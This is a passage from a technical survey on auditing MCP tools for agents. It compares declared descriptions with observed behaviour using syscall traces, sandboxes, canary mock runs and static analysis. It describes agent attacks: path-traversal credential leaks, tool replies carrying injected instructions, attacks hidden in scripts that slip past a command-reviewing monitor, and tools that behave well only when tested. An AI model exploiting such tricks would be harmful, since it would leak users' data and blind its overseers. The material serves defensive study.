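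Of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, 1,907 (9.93%) had descriptions inconsistent with what the tools do. Excluding the 2,170 tools with no description leaves 17,030, of which 11.20% were inconsistent. At least one inconsistent tool was found on 775 servers (35%), and 183 servers accounted for 60.3% of all cases. Mismatched functionality made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects 24.8%. The most common subtype was overclaimed functionality, at 35.4%.

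### Why MCPDiFF gives a different count

Four months earlier, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in *Don't believe everything you read*, using a program called MCPDiFF. It parses code in several programming languages and works out which functions call which. A language model then summarises what each chain of calls does and extracts the features described in the repository's README and similar files. MCPDiFF turns the summaries and the features into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and uses these to calculate how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers.

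Of 10,240 servers, 5,303 matched fully, 3,544 matched mostly (80% to 100% coverage), 1,079 matched partially (40% to 80%), and 314 had less than 40% coverage. Li and colleagues treat the last two groups, a total of 1,393 servers (13.6%), as substantial mismatches.

This figure can't be compared directly with 9.93%, because MCPDiFF counts servers and DCIChecker counts tools. The comparable figure from Shi and colleagues is 35% of servers. It is much higher partly because they count a server if even one of its tools is inconsistent, whereas MCPDiFF allows gaps of up to a fifth. If every server without a full match counted, MCPDiFF's share would be 48%.

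The two programs also look for different things. Li and colleagues are interested in hidden behaviour, so MCPDiFF ignores features that the documentation describes and the code lacks. This leaves out overclaiming, the largest group in the other study. But MCPDiFF starts from every function that no other function calls, whether or not a tool uses it, so it can count an unused helper, like run_shell in save_note's library, as an undisclosed feature. One of the study's main examples is killtree, an undocumented function that can stop any process, in a framework for building MCP software. Such a function is a reason to look closer, but its presence does not establish that an agent can reach it.

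Shi and colleagues also compared DCIChecker with MCPDiFF, which they rebuilt because no runnable version was available. The rebuilt version caught 90 of 197 real mismatches, and DCIChecker caught 192. This comparison favours DCIChecker because the sample came from its own output. In the more informative synthetic tests, MCPDiFF caught 38 of 40 data leaks and 26 of 40 hidden state changes, but only 11 overclaims and 3 ambiguous descriptions.

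### Whether a declaration is worth anything

All of this evidence comes from suppliers, who can easily make false claims. A malicious supplier can copy the description, schema and annotations of a legitimate note-taking tool and attach them to a program that steals passwords. A permission system cannot tell the two tools apart by their declarations, which might be a reason to ignore declarations altogether.

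A declaration alone is indeed no reason to trust a tool. DCIChecker found no fault with almost 89% of the described tools, but this gives little reassurance to a user facing an attacker, who can write any description the user would believe. However, there are three reasons not to ignore declarations.

Most mismatches between what a tool declares and what it does can be explained without dishonesty. Shi and colleagues did not measure intent, but they list ordinary causes such as imprecise wording, outdated text and features that changed during development. A vague description or a missing feature would do little to hide a theft, although overclaiming may attract a model to a tool. Among servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had their server's most common subtype of inconsistency, which suggests that shared habits and templates produce many of the errors. If the supplier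 is honest, a declaration is useful evidence, and a mismatch is a bug that the supplier can fix.

A declaration also provides something to check a tool's observed behaviour against. A connection to an unknown host means little by itself, because many tools need the network, but it is a warning if the supplier has said that the tool works only on local files. *ToolGuardian* (2026) records such mismatches as facts, and a separate policy decides whether to reject the tool, restrict it or warn the user. A dishonest supplier therefore has to disclose the harmful behaviour or risk an observation that exposes it. The supplier can avoid this risk with a vague description such as "Process some data", which almost no behaviour would contradict, so it is sensible to treat vagueness itself as a defect.

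Android researchers were checking apps against their descriptions more than a decade ago. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) compared the permissions an app requested with what its description would lead users to expect. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues) introduced CHABADA, which grouped more than 22,500 apps by the topics of their descriptions and looked for apps that used system functions differently from the rest of their group, such as a weather app that sent messages. CHABADA flagged 56% of new malware without using known malware patterns. It missed the other 44%, so an app it did not flag could still be malicious.

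A declaration limits what a tool can do if another program enforces it. If a sandbox held save_note to the manifest above, the tool could not open the user's private key or contact a second host, whatever its code contained. A supplier who wanted either kind of access would have to request it openly, unless they could change the manifest unnoticed after approval. A malicious version could still send the full text of every note to stats.example.com, because the manifest allows that connection.

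## What system-call traces show

One way to check a tool's declaration is to compare it with a trace, which is the recorded list of system calls from one run. The trace covers nearly everything the tool did to files, the network and other processes. Tracing works for any programming language and does not require the tool's source code. However, the entries are low-level, and someone has to translate them into capabilities and effects.

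### Taking a trace

On Linux, the simplest recorder is strace, which runs a program and prints a line for each system call. It uses a kernel feature that pauses the program at the start and end of every call, which can slow the program considerably. A faster method uses eBPF, a mechanism for loading small programs into the kernel. An eBPF program can record each system call without pausing the tool and can trace many processes at once, but loading it usually requires administrator rights.

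Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, used another recorder, sysdig, which logs two entries per call. The first has the time, process, thread and arguments, and the second has the return value in place of the arguments. strace puts the arguments and the return value on one line.

The trace below is an invented, much shortened example. The client has launched the server through a shell script, and the model has called save_note with the text "Dentist Tuesday 10:00". Each line shows a line number, the process number, the call with its main arguments, and the result.

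```text
 1  4100  execve("/bin/sh", "start-notes.sh")                = 0
 2  4100  clone()                                            = 4101
 3  4101  execve("/usr/bin/python3", "notes_server.py")      = 0
 4  4101  openat("/etc/ld.so.cache", read-only)              = 3
 5  4101  close(3)                                           = 0
 6  4101  openat("/usr/lib/python3/pathlib.py", read-only)   = 3
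 7  4101  close(3)                                           = 0
 8  4101  read(0, "...tools/call...save_note...")            = 148
 9  4101  openat("/home/user/notes/17964.txt", create)       = 3
10  4101  write(3, "Dentist Tuesday 10:00")                  = 21
11  4101  close(3)                                           = 0
12  4101  socket()                                           = 3
13  4101  sendto(3, "stats.example.com?", 192.0.2.53:53)     = 35
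14  4101  recvfrom(3, "203.0.113.7")                         = 51
15  4101  close(3)                                           = 0
16  4101  socket()                                           = 3
17  4101  connect(3, 203.0.113.7:443)                        = 0
18  4101  write(3, "\x17\x03\x03...")                        = 236
19  4101  close(3)                                           = 0
20  4101  write(1, "...Note saved...")                       = 74
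```

### From lines to capabilities

The analyst starts by following child processes. On line 2 the shell script creates process 4101, which then starts Python. A recorder that watched only process 4100 would have missed all the work. The process tree also links each call to the tool that caused it, even when the tool starts a separate download program and the connection is made by that program's process.

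The numbers in brackets are file descriptors. A successful openat or socket call returns one, and the process uses it to refer to that file or connection until it closes it. In this trace, descriptor 3 refers to five different things in turn. The writes on lines 10 and 18 look alike, but the first goes to a note and the second to a machine on the internet. The analyst therefore keeps a table of open descriptors for each process, and copies it when a process creates a child, because children inherit open files. Descriptors 0 and 1 are standard input and output, so lines 8 and 20 are the MCP request and reply.

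Lines 4 to 7 are start-up noise, since any Python program loads libraries this way. Real programs produce far more of it. A container is a group of processes that the system isolates from the others, and Docker is the best-known software for running containers. Wan and colleagues, for example, traced hello-world, a container that only prints a message, and found 24 different system calls. Docker had made 22 of them while preparing the container, and the program itself needed only write and exit. The analyst should set such start-up calls aside rather than delete them, because a sandbox will still have to permit them.

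Finally, the analyst groups paths and hosts. Every note gets a new file name, so a profile that listed the exact path would be useless for the next call. Lines 13 and 14 are a name lookup, which links the address 203.0.113.7 to stats.example.com. The result is short:

```text
Write  ~/notes/*.txt             evidence: lines 9-10
Net    stats.example.com:443     evidence: lines 13-18
```

These are effects (a) and (b). The first entry in the profile goes beyond the evidence, because it covers a whole folder and the run created only one file.

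### The gap in meaning

Line 18 shows that the tool sent 236 bytes to the statistics host, but not what they contained. The tool encrypts its message before passing it to the kernel, so the trace holds only the encrypted bytes. A malicious version of save_note could send the text of the note instead of its length. It would make the same calls in the same order, with a message only 19 bytes longer.

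Comparing several runs can help a little. With a note of 5,000 characters, the malicious version would send about 5,000 more bytes than before and the honest one would send two more. But a supplier could hide the difference by padding every message to the same size.

An analyst can recover the content of the tool's encrypted traffic by routing it through a proxy that decrypts it, or by recording what the tool passes to its encryption library. Planting recognisable fake data in the test makes a leak easier to spot. Even the full content may not show whether the traffic is acceptable. Most people would consider the number 21 harmless, but a company might object to any outside record of when its staff write notes.

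*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating-system layer for agents, describes the same gap for other kinds of harm. A tool's reply can contain an instruction meant to mislead the model and still be well-formed data that breaks no rule about system calls. An agent that writes a file because the user asked for it makes the same system calls as one that writes it because someone tampered with its stored memory.

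Zou and colleagues conclude that neither system-call checks nor tool-call checks are enough on their own. A tool-call check covers only the tool's name and arguments, so a malicious tool can pass it and then start other processes or open files outside its declared scope. They propose combining the two: one layer judges the call and works out which files and hosts it needs, and the kernel then restricts the tool and all its child processes to those files and hosts. As with an enforced manifest, save_note could then contact only the statistics host, but it could still send the full text of a note there.

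### What is missing from the trace

Some effects happen on other computers. When a calendar tool lists the user's events, its trace shows an encrypted exchange with the calendar company's server, and the trace looks much the same when the tool deletes an event. EffectWorld would label the first operation READ and the second DESTRUCTIVE. The same problem arises on the user's own machine when a tool sends a change to a database program, because the database makes the change in its own process.

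A trace also contains nothing about code that did not run, so this one omits effect (c), reading the attachment, with no sign that anything is missing.

A tool's work can also continue after the recording stops. The tool may start a background process that waits for an hour, or add a job to the system's scheduler. The trace will include the creation of the process or the change to the scheduler's files, which is enough to raise a warning, but not what happens later.

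Some operations bypass the usual system calls. With Linux's io_uring, a program puts requests to read files or send data in a memory queue it shares with the kernel, which carries them out without a separate system call for each. A recorder that captures only read and write calls will miss these operations.

### Isolate, an automatic translator

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) automates the translation for agents that run shell commands. Its component Isolate runs each command under strace on a disposable layer over the file system, and a policy then determines whether to keep the changes. Isolate describes what the command did in terms of 11 abstract actions, including read, copy, uploadNet (sending a file to another host) and escalatePrivilege.

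Isolate tracks processes and descriptors as described above and adds a list of the files that each process has read. It uses this list to interpret what the process does next:

| What the process does | Files it has read | Action that Isolate records |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to a file | None | write |
| Writes to a file | One | copy |
| Writes to a file | Several | concatenate |
| Sends data to a host | None | sendNet |
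| Sends data to a host | One or more | uploadNet for each file |
| Prints output | One or more | read for each file, since the model will see the output |

System calls contain only a numerical address, so a local proxy supplies the web address, headers and body of each request. Isolate records an action for both the numerical address and the name, so a false name cannot hide the real destination. Isolate ignores routine file reads at start-up unless something has modified the files.

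The table reflects Isolate's cautious assumption that everything a process has read may be present in everything it later writes, since system calls do not show what a program does with data in memory. Even a trace that misses some of a tool's effects may therefore lead the analyst to overstate how data moved between the files and hosts it records. Suppose a server keeps running between calls, and a user attaches a tax return to one note and then saves another. Because the process has already read the tax return, the second note's statistics message would count as an upload of it under Isolate's rule.

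Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, one on system administration and one on software engineering. They compared it with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command before it runs.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs wrongly blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
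| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line does not show what a script will do. This is good evidence for watching system calls instead of reading the command.

The perfect score covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and Isolate could interpret it. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other cannot be judged without reading the content, for example when an agent sabotages code in a file that it may edit. They also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so its results on unfamiliar tasks may be worse.

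Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected system files that the task had not requested. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens every file, including secret ones. Isolate cannot detect whether the agent used the files that were opened.

The translation can also contain mistakes. Sistla and colleagues had another AI agent attack Isolate, and at first 40% of the agent's attacks succeeded, partly because Isolate did not handle hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. Isolate still does not model database operations or follow background processes, and it decrypts web traffic only for simulated services. It blocks io_uring. Sistla and colleagues say that strace slowed their experiments, though they give no figure, and they suggest replacing it with eBPF.

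### Forbidding whatever the test did not show

The most obvious weakness of a trace is that the tool may behave differently on a later run. *Test Complement Exclusion*, a talk on program testing, proposes pairing automatic testing with a sandbox that blocks any behaviour the tests did not produce. *Mining Sandboxes* (2016) applies this to Android apps with a prototype, Boxmate, which generates tests, records which sensitive resources the app uses and blocks the rest. Boxmate needs less than an hour per app.

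Testing produces O, the set of observed behaviours, and the sandbox then keeps the app inside O. The tests may miss much of what the code could do, but the sandbox blocks whatever they miss. Jamrozik (2018) claims in a doctoral thesis on Boxmate that a threat either appears during testing, where it can do no damage, or is blocked afterwards.

A sandbox policy based on a test can be wrong in two ways. If the test misses legitimate behaviour, the sandbox will block it. For example, after a test with only the dentist's appointment, it would block every attachment in save_note. The policy can also permit something harmful because it happened during the test. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that if a container is malicious from the start, its malicious calls end up in the policy. The policy would permit save_note's statistics message for the same reason. The trace shows that the tool used the network,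 but not that it needed to. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests need directly for instruction files that coding agents read, by removing one requested permission at a time and checking whether the agent can still complete its task.

Wan and colleagues applied sandbox mining to eight popular Docker containers, all web servers or databases. The set of system calls stopped growing within two minutes of testing. The resulting sandboxes allowed between 66 and 105 system calls, compared with more than 300 under Docker's default rules, and slowed the databases by at most 2.14%. The sandboxes caused no false alarms in 30 typical uses, but nine of those were database commands that the tests had already run, so they are weak evidence of how the sandboxes handle unfamiliar use.

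These sandboxes also list only the names of system calls, not paths or hosts. The save_note tool could still read the user's private key and send it to any address, because the calls it needs for its ordinary work (openat, read, write and connect) are enough for the theft. The strictness of a ban on unseen behaviour therefore depends on how much detail the tests record. Wan and colleagues suggest adding the calls' arguments to the rules but expect this to cause more false alarms.

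Boxmate's original evaluation used twelve harmless apps and 18 typical uses, but no malware. In *Mining sandboxes*, Bao, Le and Lo (2018) tested 102 pairs of apps, each an original and a copy to which an attacker had added code. For each pair, they built a sandbox from tests of the original and checked whether the copy made any sensitive call outside it. The best single test generator exposed 68 of the copies, and five generators together exposed 77, or 75.5%.

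Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up*, repeated the experiment with the best of those generators on 4,076 pairs. They counted a copy as malware if at least two antivirus programs flagged it. The method caught 1,175 malicious copies and missed 1,720. Its recall was 40%, compared with 90% on the original 102 pairs, and its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

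Much of the drop came from one family of advertising malware, gappusin, which accounted for 1,337 of the copies in the large collection and only one in the small one. The method missed 1,170 of them. Handrick and colleagues took 30 apart and found that in nearly all of them the attacker had altered existing code to make the app download a different data file. The altered app makes no sensitive call that the original did not make, so, they point out, longer runs or a newer test generator would not have helped.

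## What a mock run shows

In the trace of save_note, the tool sent 236 encrypted bytes to stats.example.com, and the analyst could not read them. In a mock run, a tester calls the tool on chosen inputs in a controlled environment, with stand-ins for files, secrets and outside services. The tester can read the data the tool sends because they control the machine that receives it. The tool's own code runs unchanged, so whatever it does belongs to O, the set of observed behaviours. *ToolGuardian* ranks mock runs above system-call traces because they can also show which kinds of data a tool used and what it changed on other machines.

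### Building the environment

Programmers used stand-ins in ordinary software tests long before agents existed. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that may try up to three times to charge a card, retrying only if the bank's system times out. The test replaces the bank with a fake one that times out once and then approves the charge. A faulty version requests the charge again after the approval. The correct and faulty versions both report success, so the fault appears only in the fake bank's record of calls.

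For a mock run, the tester sets up a container with an invented home folder, including files a thief would want, and puts fake passwords in the environment variables. Fake servers with invented accounts replace the real calendar, mailbox or database. The tester points the names of outside hosts at these servers and adds their certificates to the ones the tool trusts. The tool then sends its encrypted messages to the fake servers, where the tester can read them. A tool that accepts only its own supplier's certificate won't connect, so its messages stay hidden.

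During the run, the tester records the tool's system calls, the requests that reach the fake servers, and the reply to the model. The tester also takes snapshots of the files and the fake services before and after the call. Comparing them reveals changes that a trace does not, such as the deletion of an event from a fake calendar.

Good stand-ins for real services take work to build. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents GrantBox, which runs ten real MCP servers with 122 tools in a container that resets quickly after damage. An interceptor logs the web requests the servers send. One server manages machines on Alibaba's cloud, so it still needs real cloud infrastructure. The paper leaves simulating replies from such services to future work.

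A stand-in can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Ning and colleagues had six language models and three coding agents write stand-ins for 165 testing tasks from Java and Python projects, and compared them with checked reference versions. The coding agents produced more Java stand-ins that ran, but not more faithful ones. A stand-in's replies were among the hardest parts to get right.

A wrong reply from the mock environment can hide part of what a tool does. For example, if the environment blocks the network, save_note stops with an error before it reads the attachment, so the tester never sees it read the file, even after supplying one.

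### Canaries

A canary is a unique fake value planted in a mock run so that its later appearance shows where data went. Each file, password and argument gets its own value, so the tester can also tell where the data came from. Here is a mock environment for save_note:

```text
/home/user/notes/         empty
/home/user/taxes.txt      "CANARY-TAX-91c2"
/home/user/.ssh/id_key    "CANARY-KEY-7f3a"
MAIL_PASSWORD             "CANARY-ENV-c04e"
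stats.example.com         fake server, accepts every request
all other hosts           no connection, attempt recorded

call: save_note(text="CANARY-NOTE-52bd Dentist Tuesday")
```

The run leaves this record:

```text
new file         /home/user/notes/18021.txt
                 "CANARY-NOTE-52bd Dentist Tuesday"
request body     stats.example.com/count   {"length": 32}
reply to model   "Note saved"
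```

The canary from the note, CANARY-NOTE-52bd, appears only in the notes folder, and the statistics host receives only the number 32. A malicious version that sent the full text would have included the canary in the request. The trace could show only that the tool had connected to the host, whereas the mock run shows what it sent.

This result is convincing because the message is short enough to read in full. If the tool had sent several thousand unreadable bytes, not finding the canary would mean little, since the tool could have disguised it. The tester could then repeat the run with a different note of the same length. If the two messages are identical, the recipient cannot tell from them which note the user wrote. If they differ, the tool may be sending the text, or the difference may come only from the time or a random number in the message.

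The first call had no attachment, so the record contains no sign of effect (c). A second call with /home/user/taxes.txt as the attachment produces a note that ends in CANARY-TAX-91c2, while the request still contains only a length.

Whether an automatic tester makes that second call depends on how it chooses arguments. The schema lists "attachment" only as an optional string, although it is a file path. A tester that fills only the required arguments will leave it out, and one that fills it with arbitrary text will make save_note try to open a file that does not exist. A system-call trace would show the failed attempt, which is a useful hint, but the tester still has to supply a real path to see where the contents go.

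Some testers fill arguments with hostile values instead. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, which starts a server in a container and inserts shell commands and paths that lead out of the intended folder. An eBPF program records the resulting file access, connections and commands. In a test, these runs flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers. However, five servers with quite different faults, from outdated packages to a misleading name, received the same risk score of 60.7 out of 100. The score may therefore reflect what any server does in that container, and the test included no harmless servers for comparison.

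### SandScope

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, a program that automates mock runs with canaries. The paper is mainly concerned with cases where hostile input turns an honest tool into a confused deputy, so that it returns a secret to the model. SandScope plants separate canaries in environment variables, files and arguments, then searches for them in the parts of the output that the model would see. The paper calls a match a witness. SandScope records signs of network use separately.

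SandScope can run a tool in two ways. The first uses WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, and WASI, the interface through which such programs request files and other resources. The tool receives only the environment variables and the folder that SandScope grants it, and by default SandScope blocks or controls its network access. This works only for tools that compile to WebAssembly or that a small adapter can connect to it. The second starts an unmodified MCP server and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, as an ordinary client would. It covers far more tools but does not isolate them, so Tan and colleagues advise running untrusted servers inside a separate sandbox such as Docker.

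SandScope builds its arguments from the schema. It puts a canary in text arguments, and gives arguments that look like paths the path of a file containing one. It sets numbers to small constants and true-or-false arguments to true, and picks the first option when the schema lists choices. It prioritizes tools whose names or descriptions suggest reading, listing, status or configuration, and skips tools that seem to delete, write, create, update, install or run things.

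Skipping such tools makes the scan safer but leaves out the ones that can do the most damage. If the description of save_note began with "Writes" instead of "Saves", SandScope would probably not call it. A tester with a full set of stand-ins and a container that resets has less reason to skip these tools, because a deletion there destroys only invented data.

Even if SandScope called save_note with the tax file as its attachment, it would report no witness, because the canary would go into a note and the reply to the model would still be "Note saved". To find the canary, the tester would have to search the changed files as well as the reply.

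Tan and colleagues first tried SandScope on 30 small programs written for the test. It detected 16 of the 18 with a planted leak or network signal and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless ones. The two it missed imitate malware contacting its controller, and their output contained nothing for SandScope to find.

They also tested what happens when a tool transforms the canary before returning it. A plain text search found the canary in three of seven cases: unchanged, cut to its beginning and end, and cut to its end. SandScope found it in all seven because, before searching, it undoes the transformations used in the other four: ROT13 (which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet), hexadecimal, Base64 and inserted separators. It cannot recognise a canary that the tool has encrypted, compressed, hashed or summarised, so the absence of a witness does not prove that nothing leaked.

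For a test on real software, Tan and colleagues took 100 popular MCP repositories from GitHub.

| Outcome | Repositories |
|---|---|
| In the sample | 100 |
| Ready for an attempted run | 91 |
| Failed to build | 19 |
| Failed to start or to complete MCP's opening exchange | 31 |
| Failed or timed out during a call | 6 |
| Completed a basic scan | 35 |
| Ran again with arguments built from the schema | 33 |
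| Produced at least one witness | 12 |

Most failures therefore happened before the tool had done anything. Tan and colleagues attribute them to packaging, missing dependencies, unclear entry points and credentials the scan did not have. Of the 42 dedicated MCP servers, 28 completed the scan, compared with 7 of the 49 repositories that were only related to MCP. A permission system that required a successful mock run would reject many honest tools because they are hard to install.

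The 12 repositories produced 60 witnesses, but not every witness is a vulnerability. In one, a tool for inspecting the environment returned a fake secret from an environment variable to the model, which would be dangerous if the secret were real. In another, a tool repeated an invalid repository name in an error message, so the canary only returned to where it came from. A third repository contacted an outside host although nothing in its tools' descriptions suggested network use.

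SandScope also compared signs of network use with the tools' declarations in the 33 repositories. In 19 of them, at least one tool's description suggested it could contact outside services, but the runs showed such activity in only 5 of these. Tools in the other 14 may need particular arguments, an account or a longer task before they connect. Another 4 repositories showed network activity that their declarations did not suggest, so that activity belongs in O − D.

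### MCP-FSD's three replays

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific fault, in which a tool's arguments can direct it to files that its description and setting do not justify accessing, as the attachment in save_note can. Their program, MCP-FSD, examines the source code first and uses what it finds to choose the inputs.

A language model identifies the code behind each tool, the arguments that hold paths, and any checks on those paths. MCP-FSD keeps a finding if it belongs to a callable tool that has a path argument and could return a file's contents, and if the server runs locally. It then uses the launch settings, schema, description and code to estimate which folders the tool normally needs. It plants a fake credential outside those folders and a harmless file inside them. A language model writes arguments aimed at the credential and revises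 them until one works or the attempts run out.

MCP-FSD then replays the calls under three conditions:

| Call | Sandbox | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Off | The reply contains the fake credential |
| Harmless | On | The tool works and the sandbox refuses nothing |
| Hostile | On | The reply does not contain the credential |

Running the hostile call without a sandbox shows that the tool can leak the file. Repeating it in the sandbox shows that the estimated limit prevents the leak. The harmless call is a control that checks whether the tool still works in the sandbox, since a sandbox that broke the tool completely would also prevent the leak.

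Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified 4,806 that they could start. The source screening gave results for 4,292 servers and flagged at least one possible fault in 2,818 of them, with 10,304 findings in total. The replays confirmed 150 cases, each pairing a tool with a sandbox policy. In 136 cases the exact fake credential appeared in the reply. The other 14 were confirmed by different evidence, such as a file that the tool had written. These numbers do not give the share of all MCP servers with the fault, because the servers that could be installed and run were mostly written for Node or Python and came largely from one registry.

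A plain path was enough as the hostile input in 144 of the 150 cases. The other six needed the path inside a valid file, such as a Word document or an image, because the tool would have rejected anything else before trying to open the target.

A leak can take more than one call, as it did in Anthropic's Git server. The tool git_add adds files to the next commit, and git_diff_staged shows what has been added. An earlier version of git_add accepted paths outside the project, so a hostile call could add the fake credential, and a call to git_diff_staged would then return its contents. Each call looks harmless when tested alone. Anthropic's server now rejects such paths. The same could happen with save_note if its server also offered a tool for reading notes. MCP-FSD tests only the sequences of calls that its users specify.

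Some faults never show up in a tool's reply. In a server called mcp-architect, a caller could supply a project name that made the tool write a file outside its storage folder. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by checking the files after the call, and comparing the files before and after would also reveal it. Their main test checks only for leaked contents, so it doesn't systematically measure unauthorised writes and deletions.

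The results also depend on the estimated limits, whose accuracy Huang and colleagues did not measure. MCP-FSD may report legitimate access as a fault if the estimate is too narrow, or miss a real fault if it is too wide. The harmless call does not confirm that the limit matches what the user intended, because it shows only that the tool can do one normal task within that limit.

### How many runs are enough

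A mock run shows only behaviour that occurs during it, so it helps to know how likely a series of runs is to miss something. Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and each run is independent of the others. The probability that n runs all miss it is

```text
P(miss) = (1 − p)^n
```

| Chance per run | Missed by 100 runs | Missed by 300 runs | Missed by 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
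| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, a tester needs about 3/p runs to bring the risk of missing it down to 5%. Equivalently, if n runs show nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean runs therefore suggest that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1% of runs like these, but they do not rule it out.

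If a tool has ten rare behaviours, each occurring independently in 1% of runs, there is about a 40% chance that 300 runs will miss at least one.

The formula assumes that the behaviour occurs at random, with the same probability in every run. Most software doesn't work like this. Whether save_note reads a file depends on whether the call includes an attachment, so p describes the tester's inputs more than the tool. If each run has a 50% chance of including a valid path, the chance that ten runs all miss the behaviour is about one in a thousand. If the tester never supplies a valid path, p is zero and more runs won't reveal the behaviour.

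Runs may also not be independent. Suppose a tool sends out the user's notes on one day of the year. Three hundred runs on randomly chosen days would miss this 44% of the time, but 300 runs on the same afternoon would miss it 99.7% of the time, about as often as a single run. The formula is useless for a tool that detects the mock environment and behaves well there.

Varying the runs is therefore usually better than repeating them. A tester can call the tool with and without each optional argument, try different kinds of files, change the clock and make the fake services return errors. When source code is available, the tester can use it to choose which inputs to try, as in MCP-FSD.

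### Letting a language model imitate the tool

Setting up all these stand-ins is slow. ToolEmu, a system from 2024, instead used the language model GPT-4 to produce the tools' replies. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that it imitated 311 tools in 144 test cases, and that a test took about 15 minutes instead of roughly eight hours with a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it identified. The survey calls the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate, but a false positive rate is the share of safe cases wrongly reported as failures.

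ToolEmu was designed to test agents, and it suits that purpose. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends imitating tools this way before an agent gets access to real ones, because a tester can see whether the agent tries to delete records or transfer money, with no real effects. But the method has become rare in this field. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks in the survey, one uses a language model to imitate tools, while 34 use sandboxes.

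Having a model imitate a tool gives no evidence about what the tool's code does. *PhGPO* (2026) gives the imitating model the tool's name, description and arguments, along with the task and recent calls, but not the code. Given the description of save_note, such a model would probably return "Note saved", and nothing in its input would lead it to report a message sent to stats.example.com. It would give the same answer for a password-stealing program with the same description. Its prediction comes from D, the supplier's declaration, so it adds nothing to O.

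When a model is given a tool's code, its prediction is about that particular tool, but it is still unreliable. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a tool's code, the state before a call and the call itself, and asked for the reply and the resulting state. On 300 calls that changed the state, the models predicted the exact new state 10% to 23% of the time, and 19% to 25% with reasoning turned on. Newer models may do better, and requiring an exact match is strict. For instance, no model could predict the name of a new note in save_note, because the code takes it from the clock. But values such as times appeared in at most 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they do not explain most of those failures.

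The predicted replies often looked right when the predicted state was wrong. One model, GLM-5, predicted 81.7% of the replies exactly but only 21.3% of the states. In one case, a tool accepted three wildlife observations, but four models predicted that it would refuse them. Three of the models gave invalid latitudes as the reason, although the latitudes were valid and the code did not check them.

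Some later systems imitate tools with code instead of a language model. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes imitation by language models as easy to scale but unreliable, and converts real MCP servers into Python functions instead. *MCP-Persona* (2026) starts its coded simulators from the same state as the real tools and compares the replies. On two measures of text similarity, the simulators scored about three times as high as a baseline that tended to return generic error messages. Some tests of agents still use language models to imitate tools. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses one to stand in for 281 company tools, guided by their schemas and records of real calls.

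A language model can still help in a mock run by standing in for an outside service while the real tool runs. It might act as the calendar company's server, for example, and invent plausible events. The tool's behaviour is then real, but it may depend on the invented replies. For save_note the reply hardly matters, because the code ignores what the statistics host returns. The reply matters a great deal for a tool that downloads instructions from its supplier and carries them out, because the run would show the effects of instructions the model made up.

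## What the source code shows

A mock run covers only the inputs that the tester tries. Static source analysis examines a program's code without running it, so its conclusions can cover every input. For instance, the code of save_note passes `len(text)` to the statistics host, so that message contains only a number, whatever the user writes. A program that does this kind of analysis is called an analyser, and it takes several steps to turn code into a list of effects.

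### From code to effects

Suppose the library notekit contains these two functions:

```python
import re, subprocess

def tidy(text):
    return re.sub(r"[ \t]+", " ", text)

def run_shell(command):
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The analyser first parses the code of save_note and notekit. Parsing turns text into a syntax tree, which records which parts of the text are calls, names and values. This is the tree for the line that contacts the statistics host:

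```text
Call
  function:  "post" in requests
  argument:  STATS
  argument:  json = { "length": Call
                                  function:  len
                                  argument:  text }
```

The syntax tree lets the analyser tell a real call from the same words in a comment. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 programs that look for malware on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript code. One of them, OSSGadget, raised many false alarms because it matched the names of download programs in README files and comments.

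Next, the analyser builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which. Without the functions that only compute a value, the graph looks like this, with effect types on the right:

```text
save_note --> notekit.tidy --> re.sub
          --> Path.write_text              Write
          --> requests.post                Net
          --> Path.open, write             Write
          --> Path.read_text               Read

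notekit.run_shell --> subprocess.run       Exec
```

To draw an arrow, the analyser has to work out which function a name refers to. It can link the call `note.write_text` to Python's file library only after working out that `note` is a path. The effect types come from a list, which people prepared in advance, of library functions that affect files, the network or other programs.

The analyser then starts at the tool's entry point, save_note, which is the function the server runs when a client calls the tool. It follows the arrows from there and reports every function it reaches that has an effect type. It does not reach subprocess.run, because no arrow leads from save_note to run_shell.

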